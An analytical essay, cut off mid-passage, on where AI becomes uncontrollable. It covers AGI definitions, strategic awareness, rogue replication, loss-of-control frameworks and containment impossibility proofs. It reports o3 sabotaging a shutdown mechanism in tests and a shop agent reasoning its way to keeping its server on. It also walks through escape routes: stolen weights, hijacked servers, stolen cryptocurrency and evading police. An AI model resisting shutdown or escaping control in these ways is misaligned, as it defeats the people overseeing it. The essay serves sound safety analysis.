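The best reply is that defenders can use any kind of measure, so if a system has a gap in its abilities, they will eventually find a measure that exploits the gap and defeats the system. This is persuasive, but it shows only that the system needs abilities relevant to the measures people would actually use, such as some knowledge of computers, money and human psychology. That range is wide but much narrower than everything a human can do. The reply also assumes that defenders have time to try one measure after another, which they might not have against a very fast system with narrower skills.

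General intelligence may not even be enough to make an AI uncontrollable. A single AGI with the abilities of one clever person would be like a fugitive hunted by several governments, and such people usually get caught. When these authors describe an unstoppable AGI, most of them also give it something else, such as great speed, many copies or self-improvement. Even an AGI that could beat its pursuers might not want to fight them. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do*, a forum essay that draws on evolutionary biology and game theory, argues that even a misaligned AGI is quite unlikely to subjugate or eradicate humans, and would more probably cooperate with them or adopt some other peaceful strategy. That would be better for humans, but it would not make the AGI controllable, because their safety would depend on what the AGI chose to do.

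Babcock and colleagues thought testing an AGI would be especially risky if it could find new security flaws. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, which it launched in September 2026, found and used two previously unknown flaws in V8, a Google browser engine. Few people confidently call Astra AGI. An important part of what an escaped AGI would need can therefore appear before people agree that AGI exists, though this doesn't show that Astra could survive outside OpenAI's servers.

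### Has AGI already arrived?

Astra also set off a dispute that shows how hard it is to place a line at AGI. At the launch on 3 September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people would look back on roughly this time, and perhaps this model, as when somebody created AGI. Business Standard noted that OpenAI did not formally claim this in its launch materials.

Much of the argument concerned ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a player must explore an unfamiliar game without instructions, work out its rules and goal, and make a plan. People can solve all the games. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, reports two scores for the model. Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard software, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it saves. It scored 99.9% with an adapter that also preserved its internal reasoning between requests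 and condensed long histories, and it used fewer moves than the median human on 96% of the levels.

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill that a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The foundation warned in advance that even a perfect score on its test would not prove that a system is AGI, because the test's games are closed worlds with fixed rules, unlike real life. After a near-perfect score, the foundation's president, Greg Kamradt, wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI", as quoted in Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

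Other observers judged much the same evidence differently. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the model impressive but denied that success on the test proves AGI, and predicted many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. In *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, the consultancy Forrester judged AGI by learning, collaboration and tool building, and thought Astra barely passed on two of the three. According to Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?*, Forrester's analysts admit that the learning lasts only a single session and that Astra still needs close supervision. The AGI Society thinks the published evidence does not yet justify calling Astra AGI. Brockman himself has conceded that definitions differ and that the moment of general agreement he once imagined never came.

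Later evidence has not settled the matter. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives internal OpenAI figures for October 2026. Agents finished 46% of research tasks in that range without human help, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks lasting four to eight hours, up from 13%. Work that looked complete often contained mistakes that took people a lot of effort to correct. Despite these rapid gains, the agents fall short of the standard for general intelligence in OpenAI's charter, which is outperforming humans at most valuable work. Dir.bg's *Сам Алтман твърди, че изкуственият интелект вече е по-умен от най-добрите учени* reports that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, nevertheless told a conference in Abu Dhabi that AI is now smarter than the best scientists in most cases, but offered no specific evidence.

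The gap between Astra's two scores matters for containment. Astra reached its two best scores at different reasoning settings, but the software made most of the difference. At the maximum setting, it scored 62.7% with the standard software and 98.6% with the adapter. The lower score is fairer for comparing companies, but the higher one may be more relevant to an escape, because a system running on its own rented server could keep as much memory as it needed. A developer might therefore test a model, conclude that it falls short of AGI, and be wrong about what it could do with different software. Neither score is good evidence of how Astra would fare against human opponents, because nobody changes the rules of the games to stop it from winning.

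People who favour a line at AGI can reply that what matters is whether a system finds a new approach whenever people block the old one, not the label, and that researchers can test for this without agreeing on a definition. This reply is sensible, but it replaces general intelligence with a more specific ability, which a system might have while failing many of the usual tests for AGI.

Whether the position is true also depends on how AGI is defined. If Forrester is right, AGI already exists and people still control it, at least to the extent that OpenAI decides who may use Astra and, as Live Science reports, has abandoned the planned rollout of its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns. AGI in that modest sense is not enough to make a system uncontrollable. Defenders of the position can say that they mean something far more capable, such as Aguirre's full AGI. It is much more plausible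 that people could not control such a system, but that leaves open what systems well short of that level could do.

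## The case for drawing the line earlier

People who would draw the line earlier agree that an uncontrollable AI must be able to beat whoever tries to stop it, but they deny that this requires general intelligence. Von Wendt, who defines "uncontrollable" by that test, treats the conflict as a game won by the side that gets its preferred outcome. A chess program can beat any person alive without being able to read a newspaper, because chess doesn't require that skill. Similarly, von Wendt argues, an AI in conflict with people needs only enough skill and knowledge to beat the opponents it faces.

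Von Wendt grants that this "game of dominance" is far more complex than chess. The AI must have a model of the world and use it to choose actions that lead from the present situation to its goal. It must then carry them out, by operating machines or influencing people, and adjust the plan when something goes wrong. It would have some advantages computers already have, such as fast decisions and a good memory, and von Wendt thinks skill at manipulating people could be especially useful. But it could probably manage without much of the rest of human intelligence, including moving around in space, using tools or understanding physical processes.

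He points out that companies already play a version of this game against governments. When a government introduces environmental rules, a company may lobby against them, support a friendlier party or move its factory abroad. A company can avoid correction in these ways without overpowering anyone, but it is a poor example of narrow ability because its lawyers and lobbyists have general intelligence, even if the company itself does not.

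The chess comparison has a similar weakness. The rules of chess don't allow a losing player to unplug the machine, whereas people in a conflict with an AI can try anything they think of. The more time they have, the broader the AI's skills must be for it to win. An AI that can achieve its goal in four minutes at night faces only the defences already in place, while one that has to hold out for a year also faces whatever people can invent in that time. The case for an early line is strongest for short conflicts, which is also where Wiener's worry about speed applies.

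### Strategic awareness

Von Wendt also requires the AI to recognise that it is part of its own plan, which no chess program does. He calls this "strategic awareness" and stresses that it has nothing to do with consciousness or feelings.

Suppose a company tells an agent to sell as much as possible in its online shop during December, and technicians plan to switch off the agent's server on the 10th. An agent whose model of the world covers only prices and customers will plan for the whole month and stop on the 10th. An agent that also represents the server, the technicians and its own role can work out that later sales depend on whether it is still running. Keeping the server on then becomes a means to the sales target, just as a discount is, even if nobody gave the agent a desire to survive.

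The same reasoning applies if the company decides to change the agent's goal, since a new goal would mean fewer sales. Extra computing power and data would help with almost any goal, so the agent also has a reason to acquire them. Von Wendt thinks strategic awareness leads to these intermediate aims automatically, whatever the main goal, and that they will often bring the AI into conflict with people who want to control it.

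"Automatically" is too strong. An agent that gave enough weight to obeying its operators would obey the shutdown instruction even if it understood how this would affect sales. Von Wendt himself accepts that an AI that really had to ask people about every decision would not be uncontrollable, though he doubts that such a slow system would be very useful.

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability, describes tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. o3 resisted less when the prompt told it to allow "the machine", rather than "yourself", to be shut down. When the prompt warned models that they would never run again, those that already resisted did so more often. Von Wendt could fairly cite these results as support, since resistance increased as the prompt connected the shutdown more closely to the model. But a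 model with a firm grasp of its situation should realize that shutting down the machine would stop it too, so the models may have been reacting partly to the wording.

An agent that wants to avoid shutdown may also have no reason to copy itself. *How to Count AIs* points out that if the agent's goal is to finish a task itself, a copy on another server may count as a different agent whose success doesn't matter to the original. The shop's agent would gain from a copy because its goal is for sales to be made, regardless of who makes them.

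Von Wendt takes the term "strategic awareness" from Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), where it has a broader and more demanding meaning. For Carlsmith, an agent has strategic awareness if the models it uses for planning represent fairly accurately what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people and the real world. Roughly, such an agent could predict about as well as a person what would happen if it resisted being switched off, and would use that prediction in its plans. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, but it lacks strategic awareness because its models cover only the Go board. It cannot represent being shut down, so it cannot plan to prevent it.

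Carlsmith is concerned with agents that combine this awareness with planning and "advanced capability", meaning that they outperform the best humans at some set of tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as hacking, scientific research, persuasion or military strategy. He says such a system need not be AGI or superintelligent. His account is a more careful version of von Wendt's, since it requires exceptional skill at only some tasks but also a broad enough understanding for the system to know what to use that skill for.

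### Why von Wendt avoids the term AGI

Von Wendt recommends warning of "uncontrollable AI" rather than AGI or superintelligence. He finds the latter terms vague, so people can mean different things by them, and he thinks vague problems are easy to ignore. The terms also make the human mind the standard, which implies that nothing can go badly wrong until a machine is "smarter than us". Someone who believes machines could never be conscious may conclude that AGI is impossible and stop worrying, although consciousness probably has nothing to do with the danger. Many people also associate AGI with science fiction.

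He also has a political reason. Leading AI companies are committed to building AGI, so they would fiercely oppose a ban on it, but few would say publicly that they wanted to build something uncontrollable. He therefore suggests it would be reasonable to ban uncontrollable AI unless its developer can prove it is beneficial.

Most of these are reasons to expect that a phrase will persuade people, but they don't show where control would fail. "Uncontrollable" isn't very precise either, because writers have used it to mean many things. Von Wendt admits that nobody yet knows exactly which abilities an AI would need to be uncontrollable, and calls this a promising field for research. But his complaint about the human standard matters in practice, because governments that prepare for the year in which forecasters expect AGI will be too late if a system with fewer abilities is already uncontrollable.

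### Rogue replication, step by step

The most detailed attempts to specify which abilities would be enough concern an AI that escapes and survives on its own. METR calls this "rogue replication" and applies the term to AI systems that can acquire the resources they need to operate independently of humans, keep those resources, and evade shutdown. The model escapes, obtains money and computing power, copies itself, and keeps evading the people trying to find it. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have described similar dangers, and *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) notes that such accounts always include self-replication as a core capability. Some of these stages require a much broader range of abilities than others.

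A model may need no ability at all to get out of containment, because a developer can publish its weights or a thief can steal them. To break out alone, it would need skill at finding security flaws and perhaps at deceiving its operators. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the weights of the leading open models at about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary disk, so file size is not much of an obstacle.

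Computing power is harder to obtain. To rent even a small cluster of GPUs, the model would have to earn money, open accounts and pass identity checks, all of which involve dealing with people and businesses. But if it were very good at breaking into computers, it could steal cryptocurrency or run on hijacked servers. One narrow skill would then replace several broader ones. The servers' owners would often notice the activity on their expensive GPUs, so the model would have to keep moving.

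Setting up another copy is ordinary technical work. The agent transfers the files, installs some software and starts the program, and after doing this once it can write a script to do it again. Keeping the copies running is harder, because machines break and connections fail. The number of copies will also grow only if each one, on average, obtains more computing power than it uses. If a server costs $500 a day and the copy on it earns $400, the copies will eventually run out of money, however good they are at copying themselves.

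Evading shutdown requires the broadest abilities, because hosting companies, banks and the police all have different ways of stopping the model. METR expects that an agent trying to evade shutdown would have to carry out much more complex operations, and do so much more reliably. The agent may be shut down before it can correct a mistake that an employee could usually fix the next day.

Natural selection might make up for some of the missing understanding. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that copies better at avoiding detection or making money would tend to replace the others. Bacteria become resistant to antibiotics this way without understanding medicine. But selection requires differences, and copies of the same weights differ only if something changes their instructions, notes or weights. It also requires a great many failures, which bacteria can sustain more easily than a program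 that needs a GPU server for each attempt.

Hossaini, in *Modelling the Threat from AI*, takes the biological comparison further, arguing that the nearer threat is strong agency of the kind organisms have, which does not depend on high intelligence. An organism uses energy from its surroundings to maintain and reproduce itself, whereas present AI systems pursue only goals that come from outside. A program with an organism's kind of agency might be very hard to get rid of, so Hossaini's argument is a good reason to think that fairly unintelligent software could become uncontainable. It is a weaker reason to think that such software could defeat nearly everything people did to limit it. Barnett writes that some self-replicating systems might spread widely and still be far from able to cause large-scale harm, but that a catastrophically dangerous one could be extraordinarily difficult to shut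 down.

### How capable would it have to be?

METR estimates how capable agents are by their "time horizon", the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the agent completes half the time. In November 2025 it put the time horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, at about 2 hours 40 minutes. Its deliberately aggressive projection for OpenAI's models was 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, with 20 hours as a rough upper limit. METR judged that even 20 hours would be too little for rogue replication. For example, it thought an expert would need longer than that to set up a language model to keep running through hardware failures, which is close to what an escaped model would have to do for itself. *The AI Risk Spectrum* puts the threshold at tasks that last weeks.

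These figures are well above what METR measured in 2025, but they need not amount to AGI, which by METR's standard includes the ability to complete expert projects that last for months. A system that could handle several weeks of computer work and some fraud might be able to survive without meeting that standard.

Reliability may matter more than task length. METR expected agents to succeed 80% of the time on tasks about a quarter as long as their ordinary time horizon. An agent with a 20-hour horizon would therefore fail about one in five jobs that take an expert five hours. If it had to complete ten such jobs in a row to survive, and couldn't recover from a failure, its chance of surviving would be about 11% (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107).

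Having many copies improves these odds, so someone who favours an early line can argue that an agent needs much less skill than a lone human fugitive. If a hundred copies each had an independent 11% chance of surviving, at least one would almost certainly survive. But the copies' chances would not be independent, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, and investigators who catch one learn what to look for in the rest. Having many copies therefore protects an escaped model well against random accidents, but much less against people who are studying it.

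The six months covered by METR's projection have passed, and its later findings were less reassuring. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), four companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", meaning groups of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. It also concluded that the agents lacked the means to make these deployments highly robust, though it expected robustness to increase substantially within months. This suggests that agents can start a rogue deployment before they can withstand serious opposition, as we would expect from the comparison of the stages. Because the report concerns agents inside companies, it is only indirect evidence of how an escaped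 model would do.

A person could also do some of the work for the AI. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) distinguishes an agent that someone deliberately launches from one that starts replicating on its own initiative, and notes that the second faces additional barriers. Someone who launches an agent can supply the weights, the first server and the goal. The agent then needs fewer abilities to begin spreading, but must later cope with people's attempts to stop it. If the person who launched it keeps helping, those trying to stop it face a human opponent with a powerful tool, and the AI's lack of general intelligence matters less.

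The forum post *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* argues that people discuss rogue replication too little, because AI will be so beneficial before it can replicate and adapt that people will find it hard to stop development, and afterwards it will be too late. Sceptics reply that an escaped model would be short of money and constantly have to evade capture, while companies would be deliberately running millions of other models with much more computing power and on more sensitive work. They add that some of those models might be misaligned too. If the sceptics are right, rogue replication may be possible below general intelligence without being the most likely way for people to lose control.

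### Would the necessary skills amount to general intelligence?

The main objection to an early line is that the list of skills an uncontrollable AI would need keeps growing. An escaped AI would have to break into computers, make money, deceive people, anticipate the police, plan for months and change its plans when they failed. Carlsmith's strategic awareness adds the ability to understand power about as well as a human does. An AI that could do all this would seem to have general intelligence in any ordinary sense, so von Wendt may only have described AGI without using the word.

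The usual argument for drawing the line earlier is that AI abilities are very uneven. METR observed in 2025 that agents could solve many difficult coding problems that take a person an hour, yet made catastrophic errors when they stocked a vending machine or organised a simple party. More recently, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had found two unknown flaws in a browser engine, while Forrester's analysts thought it still needed close supervision. A system could therefore be far better than people at computer intrusion and worse than most of them at many everyday jobs. It would fail a test for AGI, but its strength might make up for its weaknesses. For example, if it couldn't persuade anyone to rent it a server, it might hijack one.

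This is a good reply in principle, but METR's examples also show a difficulty with it. Stocking a vending machine means buying goods, setting prices and not running out of money. Organising a party means making arrangements with people who may not do as they promised. An escaped model would need the same abilities to pay for its servers. Unevenness helps an AI only if its opponents can't exploit its weak points, and they will be looking for them. On this evidence, the agents of 2025 were weak at things an escaped model would need to do well. That may change, because developers could improve a system's business sense before it has caught up with people at everything else.

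The objection also assumes that breadth is difficult to achieve. That was reasonable when the best-known AI programs played board games, since AlphaGo would have needed entirely different knowledge to resist a shutdown. But a language model learns a little about nearly everything from its training text, including banks, police work and how people switch off computers. Its knowledge may be shallow, and Carlsmith adds that a system must use such knowledge in its own planning to count as strategically aware. Still, a system might combine an ordinary understanding of many subjects with extraordinary skill at one or two. It would be broader than the chess comparison suggests but have much less all-round ability than AGI.

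If AGI is defined as any system able to defeat people, the line falls at AGI by definition. But nobody could use that line as a warning, because the only way to find out whether a system had crossed it would be to see whether people could stop it. Existing tests for AGI don't measure that. A developer who waited for a high score on all ten of Hendrycks and colleagues' abilities might wait too long, since an escaped agent could make up for a poor long-term memory by keeping notes in a file.

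A system with a narrow skill might also cause a loss of control indirectly. Barnett argues that governments should restrain weaker systems that can speed up AI development, because these may produce catastrophically dangerous successors. An AI that was brilliant at AI research but mediocre at everything else could be easy to switch off and still help design a system that wasn't. People should therefore perhaps act well before they would lose control, even if the weaker system can itself be controlled.

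Carlsmith is more cautious than von Wendt about what his conditions establish. He deliberately set them low enough to include some systems that might not be very threatening, even in large numbers. He aimed for conditions that are necessary for a system to be dangerous but not sufficient, and he doubts that any capability threshold could be both.

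## The case against any single line

Carlsmith's doubt about capability thresholds leads to a third position, that there is no single line. On this view, people have more or less control over an AI depending on how capable it is, where they put it and what they let it do. The level of capability at which nobody could stop an AI would therefore vary with its situation, just as the speed at which a car becomes dangerous depends on whether it is on an empty motorway or outside a school.

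### Degrees of lost control

In November 2025 Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed placing each failure on two axes, severity and persistence. Severity is how many people the failure affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to stop both the AI and any harm it has already set off. If an AI spreads a rumour that starts a run on a bank, switching off the AI does not stop the run.

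They distinguish three degrees:

- Deviation does a little harm and is easy to stop. A user told Operator, an OpenAI agent, only to find the cheapest option, and it made the purchase without asking, though OpenAI had trained it to ask first.
- Bounded loss of control does great damage, and people can end it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. In one published scenario, an AI that protects computer systems across many industries decides that human delays are a security risk and locks out the administrators. Hospitals and ports slow to a crawl. People take the systems offline, but the AI persists in firmware and backups, so recovery is slow.
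- Strict loss of control is total and permanent. In *AI 2027*, a forecast in story form by Kokotajlo and colleagues (2025), an AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030.

Stix and colleagues count only the second and third, bounded and strict, as loss of control. They put the boundary at about $1.4 billion of damage, the US government's 2011 threshold for treating a cyberattack on data as a national event, adjusted for inflation. They had reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of which had enough detail for a cost estimate. All 12 were above the threshold, with eight classed as bounded and four as strict. They infer that "loss of control" normally means something bigger than any AI incident up to that time.

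This is good evidence of how writers use the phrase, but weaker evidence of where control fails. People who write scenarios about AI risk tend to choose dramatic failures and rarely invent stories about minor ones, such as an agent buying the wrong item.

The two axes are also less independent than they look. Stix and colleagues found persistence hard to estimate separately, so they used the same cost estimate for both axes, because longer-lasting harm usually costs more. Every scenario therefore falls on the diagonal of their chart, and a very expensive failure that lasted an hour would appear as persistent as an equally expensive one that lasted for years.

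In one of Stix and colleagues' 12 cases, an AI email assistant gradually makes its users more anxious and distrustful. They estimate the medical costs at $6.3 billion a year, assuming that the assistant raises the rate of anxiety disorders among American adults by one percentage point. That cost makes the case a bounded loss of control, the category for harms that are hard to stop, though the assistant's makers could presumably withdraw it in an afternoon. The harm in the story is hard to notice, which takes years. Wiener's factory owner had the same problem. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that cost is an imperfect measure, and leave cases where severity and persistence diverge to later research.

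### One model in different places

According to Stix and colleagues, researchers have not agreed on which abilities an AI needs to cause a loss of control, or even whether self-replication is one of them. Nor have they agreed on how much of each ability it needs or how several moderate abilities might combine. Stix and colleagues therefore recommend focusing on three things outside the AI, which people can adjust now.

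Deployment context covers both the setting an AI works in and the job it does there. A military AI that transcribes old archives works in the same setting as one that selects targets, but its mistakes matter much less. Affordances are the means of acting available in the AI's environment, such as an email account or an internet connection. Permissions are what the operators authorise the AI to do with those means. For instance, an agent might have access to a social media site but permission only to read it.

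Suppose a public library uses a model to answer questions about opening hours. When it starts to give wrong answers, a librarian closes the program and answers the questions by phone. A power company uses the same model to balance supply and demand across a region. Five years later, most of the engineers who used to do this by hand have retired. The off switch works as well as the library's, but pressing it may black out a million homes.

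Suppose the company also gives the model an account for renting servers and permission to start a new copy of itself whenever one fails. An engineer who shuts down a copy finds another running in its place, and has to locate the account before she can stop them all. The model is no cleverer than it was in the library and has no goal of surviving. It treats the shutdown as a failure and starts a new copy, as the company told it to.

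Stopping the model would be disruptive because the company depends on it, and the automatic copies would slow the process. Neither problem makes the model uncontrollable in von Wendt's sense, because the company could cancel the account and accept the blackout if it had to. But the company would learn very little about how hard the model would be to turn off from a test of the model's abilities.

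The obvious precaution is to give an AI only the access and authority its task requires. Stix and colleagues recommend this but expect it to weaken over time. A tightly restricted agent is less useful, so competition will push people to loosen the restrictions. A very capable AI might also persuade someone to extend its permissions, or find a way around them. That limits the argument from surroundings, because an AI's surroundings are separate from its abilities only while it cannot change them itself.

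### Control as the ability to reach goals

Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set goals and reach them, which moves the question away from the AI altogether. The goals must be plausible, people must reach them reliably, and reaching them must take some action, so wanting the sun to rise doesn't count as controlling it.

Their definition has four requirements, which a heating system can illustrate. Suppose an office manager wants to keep the rooms at 20°C. She must be able to set this goal and change it if the staff complain. She also needs a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting. A thermometer measures the temperature, a thermostat compares it with the target, the heater switches on or off, and the thermometer measures again. If the thermometer is above a radiator, the loop will fail even though the heater works.

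The third requirement is the requisite variety of Ashby's law, which here means having enough possible responses to whatever the surroundings do. If the office loses 5 kilowatts of heat on an ordinary winter day and 12 in a blizzard, an 8-kilowatt heater can hold 20°C on the ordinary day but not in the blizzard, however good the thermostat is. Speed matters too, since a powerful heater is little use if the thermostat takes one reading a day. Unused capacity doesn't help either. If the manager caps a 15-kilowatt heater at 8 to save fuel, the office will be just as cold in the blizzard as it would be with the 8-kilowatt heater.

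Finally, the smaller goals within the system must serve the main one. If a maintenance firm earns a bonus for cutting the fuel bill, it may turn the heating down whenever the manager is away. Strict rules can prevent this, but Chin and colleagues point out that they often reduce variety. A firm that is forbidden to touch the thermostat cannot help when a blizzard arrives at the weekend, and an AI agent with very few permissions is limited in the same way.

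One argument against a single line is that people can lose control through AI far below superintelligence, and that some already have. Its proponents cite courts swamped with fake evidence made by AI and research journals swamped with fake submissions. Suppose a court clerk can check 20 documents a day, and 15 arrive. If cheap AI raises the number to 200, forgeries will get through even if each one is crude, and the court will lose control of its records without any AI gaining control of anything.

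Control can also fail at one level and hold at another. If one lorry crashes, a delivery company can send another, but if an earthquake stops most of its lorries, the company has lost control of its deliveries. Chin and colleagues therefore think people should always ask at what level control has failed, as well as who has lost it.

Their conclusion follows from their definition, but the definition is very broad. Recessions and floods also stop people from reaching their goals, and so does the blizzard. More importantly, whether people can reach their goals is a different question from whether they control an AI. The forger's AI has an off switch and does exactly what the forger wants, while people might reach all their goals with the help of an AI that nobody could switch off. Chin and colleagues accept this, since they want to show how humanity could keep what it cares about without directly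 controlling AI. But their first requirement makes such an arrangement look fragile, because people would be relying on the AI's agreement and might change their minds about something it was determined to do.

### Losing control gradually

Control might also erode so slowly that no particular event marks the loss. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas, Ammann and colleagues, 2025), as Chin and colleagues summarise it, describes how the economy, culture and the state could each drift away from what people want as AI changes them step by step. Incentives would cause this drift, and people could lose most of their influence even if no AI ever disobeyed an order. For example, a government that needs its citizens' taxes and labour has a reason to listen to them, and would have less reason if AI supplied both.

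Bollinger and colleagues, who interviewed 14 practitioners in fields such as AI security and digital investigation, describe a similar process inside institutions. As an agent proves useful, the people overseeing it check its work less critically, lose track of what it has done, and hand over decisions they never meant to give up. Present AI already has the abilities this requires, and the process is hard to detect by watching the AI. Suppose an official overturns one in ten of an agent's decisions about benefit claims in January, and none in December. The agent may have improved, or the official may have stopped reading the decisions, and someone would have to watch the official to find out which.

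Barrett and colleagues borrow a method from safety engineering to look for weaknesses in arrangements like this one. STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) treats safety as a matter of control. A system is safe while it stays within set limits, and if it leaves them, its controls have failed. In STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), which is based on STAMP, analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the dangerous states that could lead to them. They then diagram what controls what, identify the control actions that would be unsafe, and work out what could cause those actions.

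In the benefits office, the diagram would include the official, the agent, the reports she receives about it and the procedure for overruling it. If the reports give only weekly averages, she cannot see that the agent is refusing every claim from one town. If overruling it takes 20 minutes and she has 50 cases a day, she will rarely do it. Neither problem involves a broken part. Barrett and colleagues stress that an AI can work exactly as its makers trained it to and still create a hazard. They add that small weaknesses may accumulate until control suddenly fails.

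They developed the method for a simple arrangement with a single controller. They leave out alignment and do not fully address groups of agents or self-improving AI. They say it is an open question whether the method would work for AGI. The method seems best suited to weaknesses that don't change while people look for them. An AI trying to hide the refused claims could alter the reports.

Growing dependence may not be a loss of control. A modern city can hardly go a week without electricity, yet nobody calls electricity uncontrollable, because people still decide where the cables go and what the power stations do. Dependence removes the option of stopping, but the loss is more serious when people also can't direct or correct what they depend on. The official who has stopped reading no longer does either, though she could start again tomorrow. A whole society might find it much harder to start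 again, because the people who knew how to do the work might be gone.

### Does the term still warn of anything?

If control comes in degrees, every guardrail failure is a small loss of control. An AI that tells a forbidden joke would then differ only in degree from one that seizes a power grid, and people can easily ignore a warning that covers both. Stix and colleagues leave deviations out of their definition partly because they fear that vague definitions will lead people to raise false alarms. They read the EU Code's broad wording as leaving deviations out too, because the Code treats loss of control as a systemic risk, with a significant effect on the EU market.

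One way to pick out the cases that matter is by whether the loss of control persists. Chin and colleagues compare a lorry driver who skids on a wet road and regains control with one who skids and dies. Most guardrail failures are like the first skid, because someone notices, closes the program and repairs the damage.

However, persistence is a matter of degree, and when control is first lost, nobody can be sure whether the loss will last. A figure such as $1.4 billion does not mark any change in how hard an AI is to stop, and Stix and colleagues do not claim that their boundaries are exact.

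Things that vary by degree can still have sharp limits. Chin and colleagues note that the *Titanic* could have stayed afloat with four ruptured compartments, but sank because the iceberg ruptured five. An escaped model may likewise multiply if its copies earn slightly more than their servers cost, and die out if they earn slightly less. In both cases a small difference determines whether people can recover, so a model's ability to persist does provide a line. But the line's position also depends on the model's surroundings, since cheaper servers or slower police would move it even if the model stayed the same.

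Stix and colleagues come close to drawing such a line themselves. They describe a "state of vulnerability", in which an AI has or could acquire enough ability, resources and permissions to cause a loss of control as soon as something goes wrong. They expect society to reach this state under pressure to give AI more to do, and they doubt that it would keep avoiding a loss of control afterwards. They write that "every deployment is a roll of the dice", because even a perfectly aligned AI can malfunction.

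This argument is persuasive if the annual risk stays the same. A 1% risk each year adds up to about 63% over a century (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). But if better safeguards halved the risk every year, the total would never exceed 2%. The conclusion therefore depends on whether people can improve their defences faster than AI outgrows them.

Such a line depends on the combination of an AI and its surroundings, so no test of the AI alone could find it. That seems right for a model like the one in the library and the power company, but less convincing for an AI that can arrange its own surroundings. Stix and colleagues think this ability is one of two ways society could become vulnerable. The library model's job of answering questions about opening hours would hardly matter if it could persuade the librarian to open a server account and then steal the money to pay for it.

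## What the impossibility proofs show

The dispute so far depends on judgments about what an AI and its opponents could do. A mathematical proof would be stronger evidence. Haider's *The Impossibility of AI Containment* argues that results from logic and computer science "collectively prove the impossibility of AI containment" for AGI and superintelligence. If so, mathematics might settle that the line falls at AGI. The most direct of these results is a proof that Alfonseca and colleagues posted in 2016 and published in a journal in 2021. Their proof rests on a much older result about whether computer programs stop.

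### The halting problem

A program that counts down from ten to zero stops, while one that prints "hello" and returns to its first line runs for ever. The halting problem is to find a single method that correctly determines, for any program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Turing proved in 1936 that no such method exists.

Running a program for a limited time can't show that it will never stop. As Evans points out in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, someone who gives up after a million steps will be wrong about a program that stops at step 1,000,001. Watching for repetition works better, because a computer that returns to exactly the same state will repeat the same loop for ever. But this method misses a program that keeps writing new digits, which never stops and never returns to an earlier state.

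Turing's proof covers every possible method. Suppose a programmer claims to have a program, Halts, that always correctly predicts whether a program will stop. A rival can write a program called Contrary that runs Halts on Contrary's own code, then loops forever if Halts predicts it will stop and stops if Halts predicts it will loop forever. Halts is wrong either way, and the same construction works against any replacement for it.

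Contrary is an artificial program, but more natural ones can also be hard to predict. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, describes a program that searches the even numbers above two and acts only if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists. Nobody has proved it, so nobody knows whether this very short program will ever act.

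### From halting to harm

Alfonseca and colleagues ask whether a guard could check an AI before letting it act. They imagine a function Harm(R, D), where R is a program and D is its input, which for an AI would be the state of the world. Harm must always finish. It must return TRUE if running R on D would harm humans, and FALSE if it would not. They make the guard's job easier by assuming that someone has already defined harm precisely, and then show that even so nobody could write Harm:

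1. Take any program T and any input I. T runs sealed off from the outside world, so running it hurts nobody.
2. Write a program called HaltHarm, which runs T on I and, if T ever finishes, does something that harms humans.
3. HaltHarm then harms humans if T halts on I, and is harmless if T runs for ever.
4. Apply Harm to HaltHarm. The answer also settles whether T halts on I.
5. T and I could be anything, so Harm would solve the halting problem. Turing proved that nothing can, so Harm cannot exist.

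For example, if T is a program that stops only when it finds an exception to Goldbach's conjecture, a guard that could always judge HaltHarm correctly would settle the conjecture.

Alfonseca and colleagues extend the result from harm to containment by defining a second function, Control(R, D), which blocks R if running it on D would harm humans and otherwise lets it run. Anyone who had Control could tell whether a program was harmful by checking whether Control let it run, so Control is impossible too. To apply this to superintelligence, they assume that a superintelligent machine could run any program on any input, and that at least one action open to it would harm people. They conclude that no single algorithm can solve the containment problem in every case.

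### Cohen's contradictory virus

Cohen had reached a similar result about three decades earlier, in *Cure of Computer Viruses* (1984), and published it in *Computer Viruses* (1987). He asked whether a detector could recognise every virus by examining its code. He described a "contradictory virus" that runs the detector on itself and then makes the detector's answer wrong. If the detector classifies it as a virus, it infects nothing, and so is not a virus. If the detector clears it, it infects another program.

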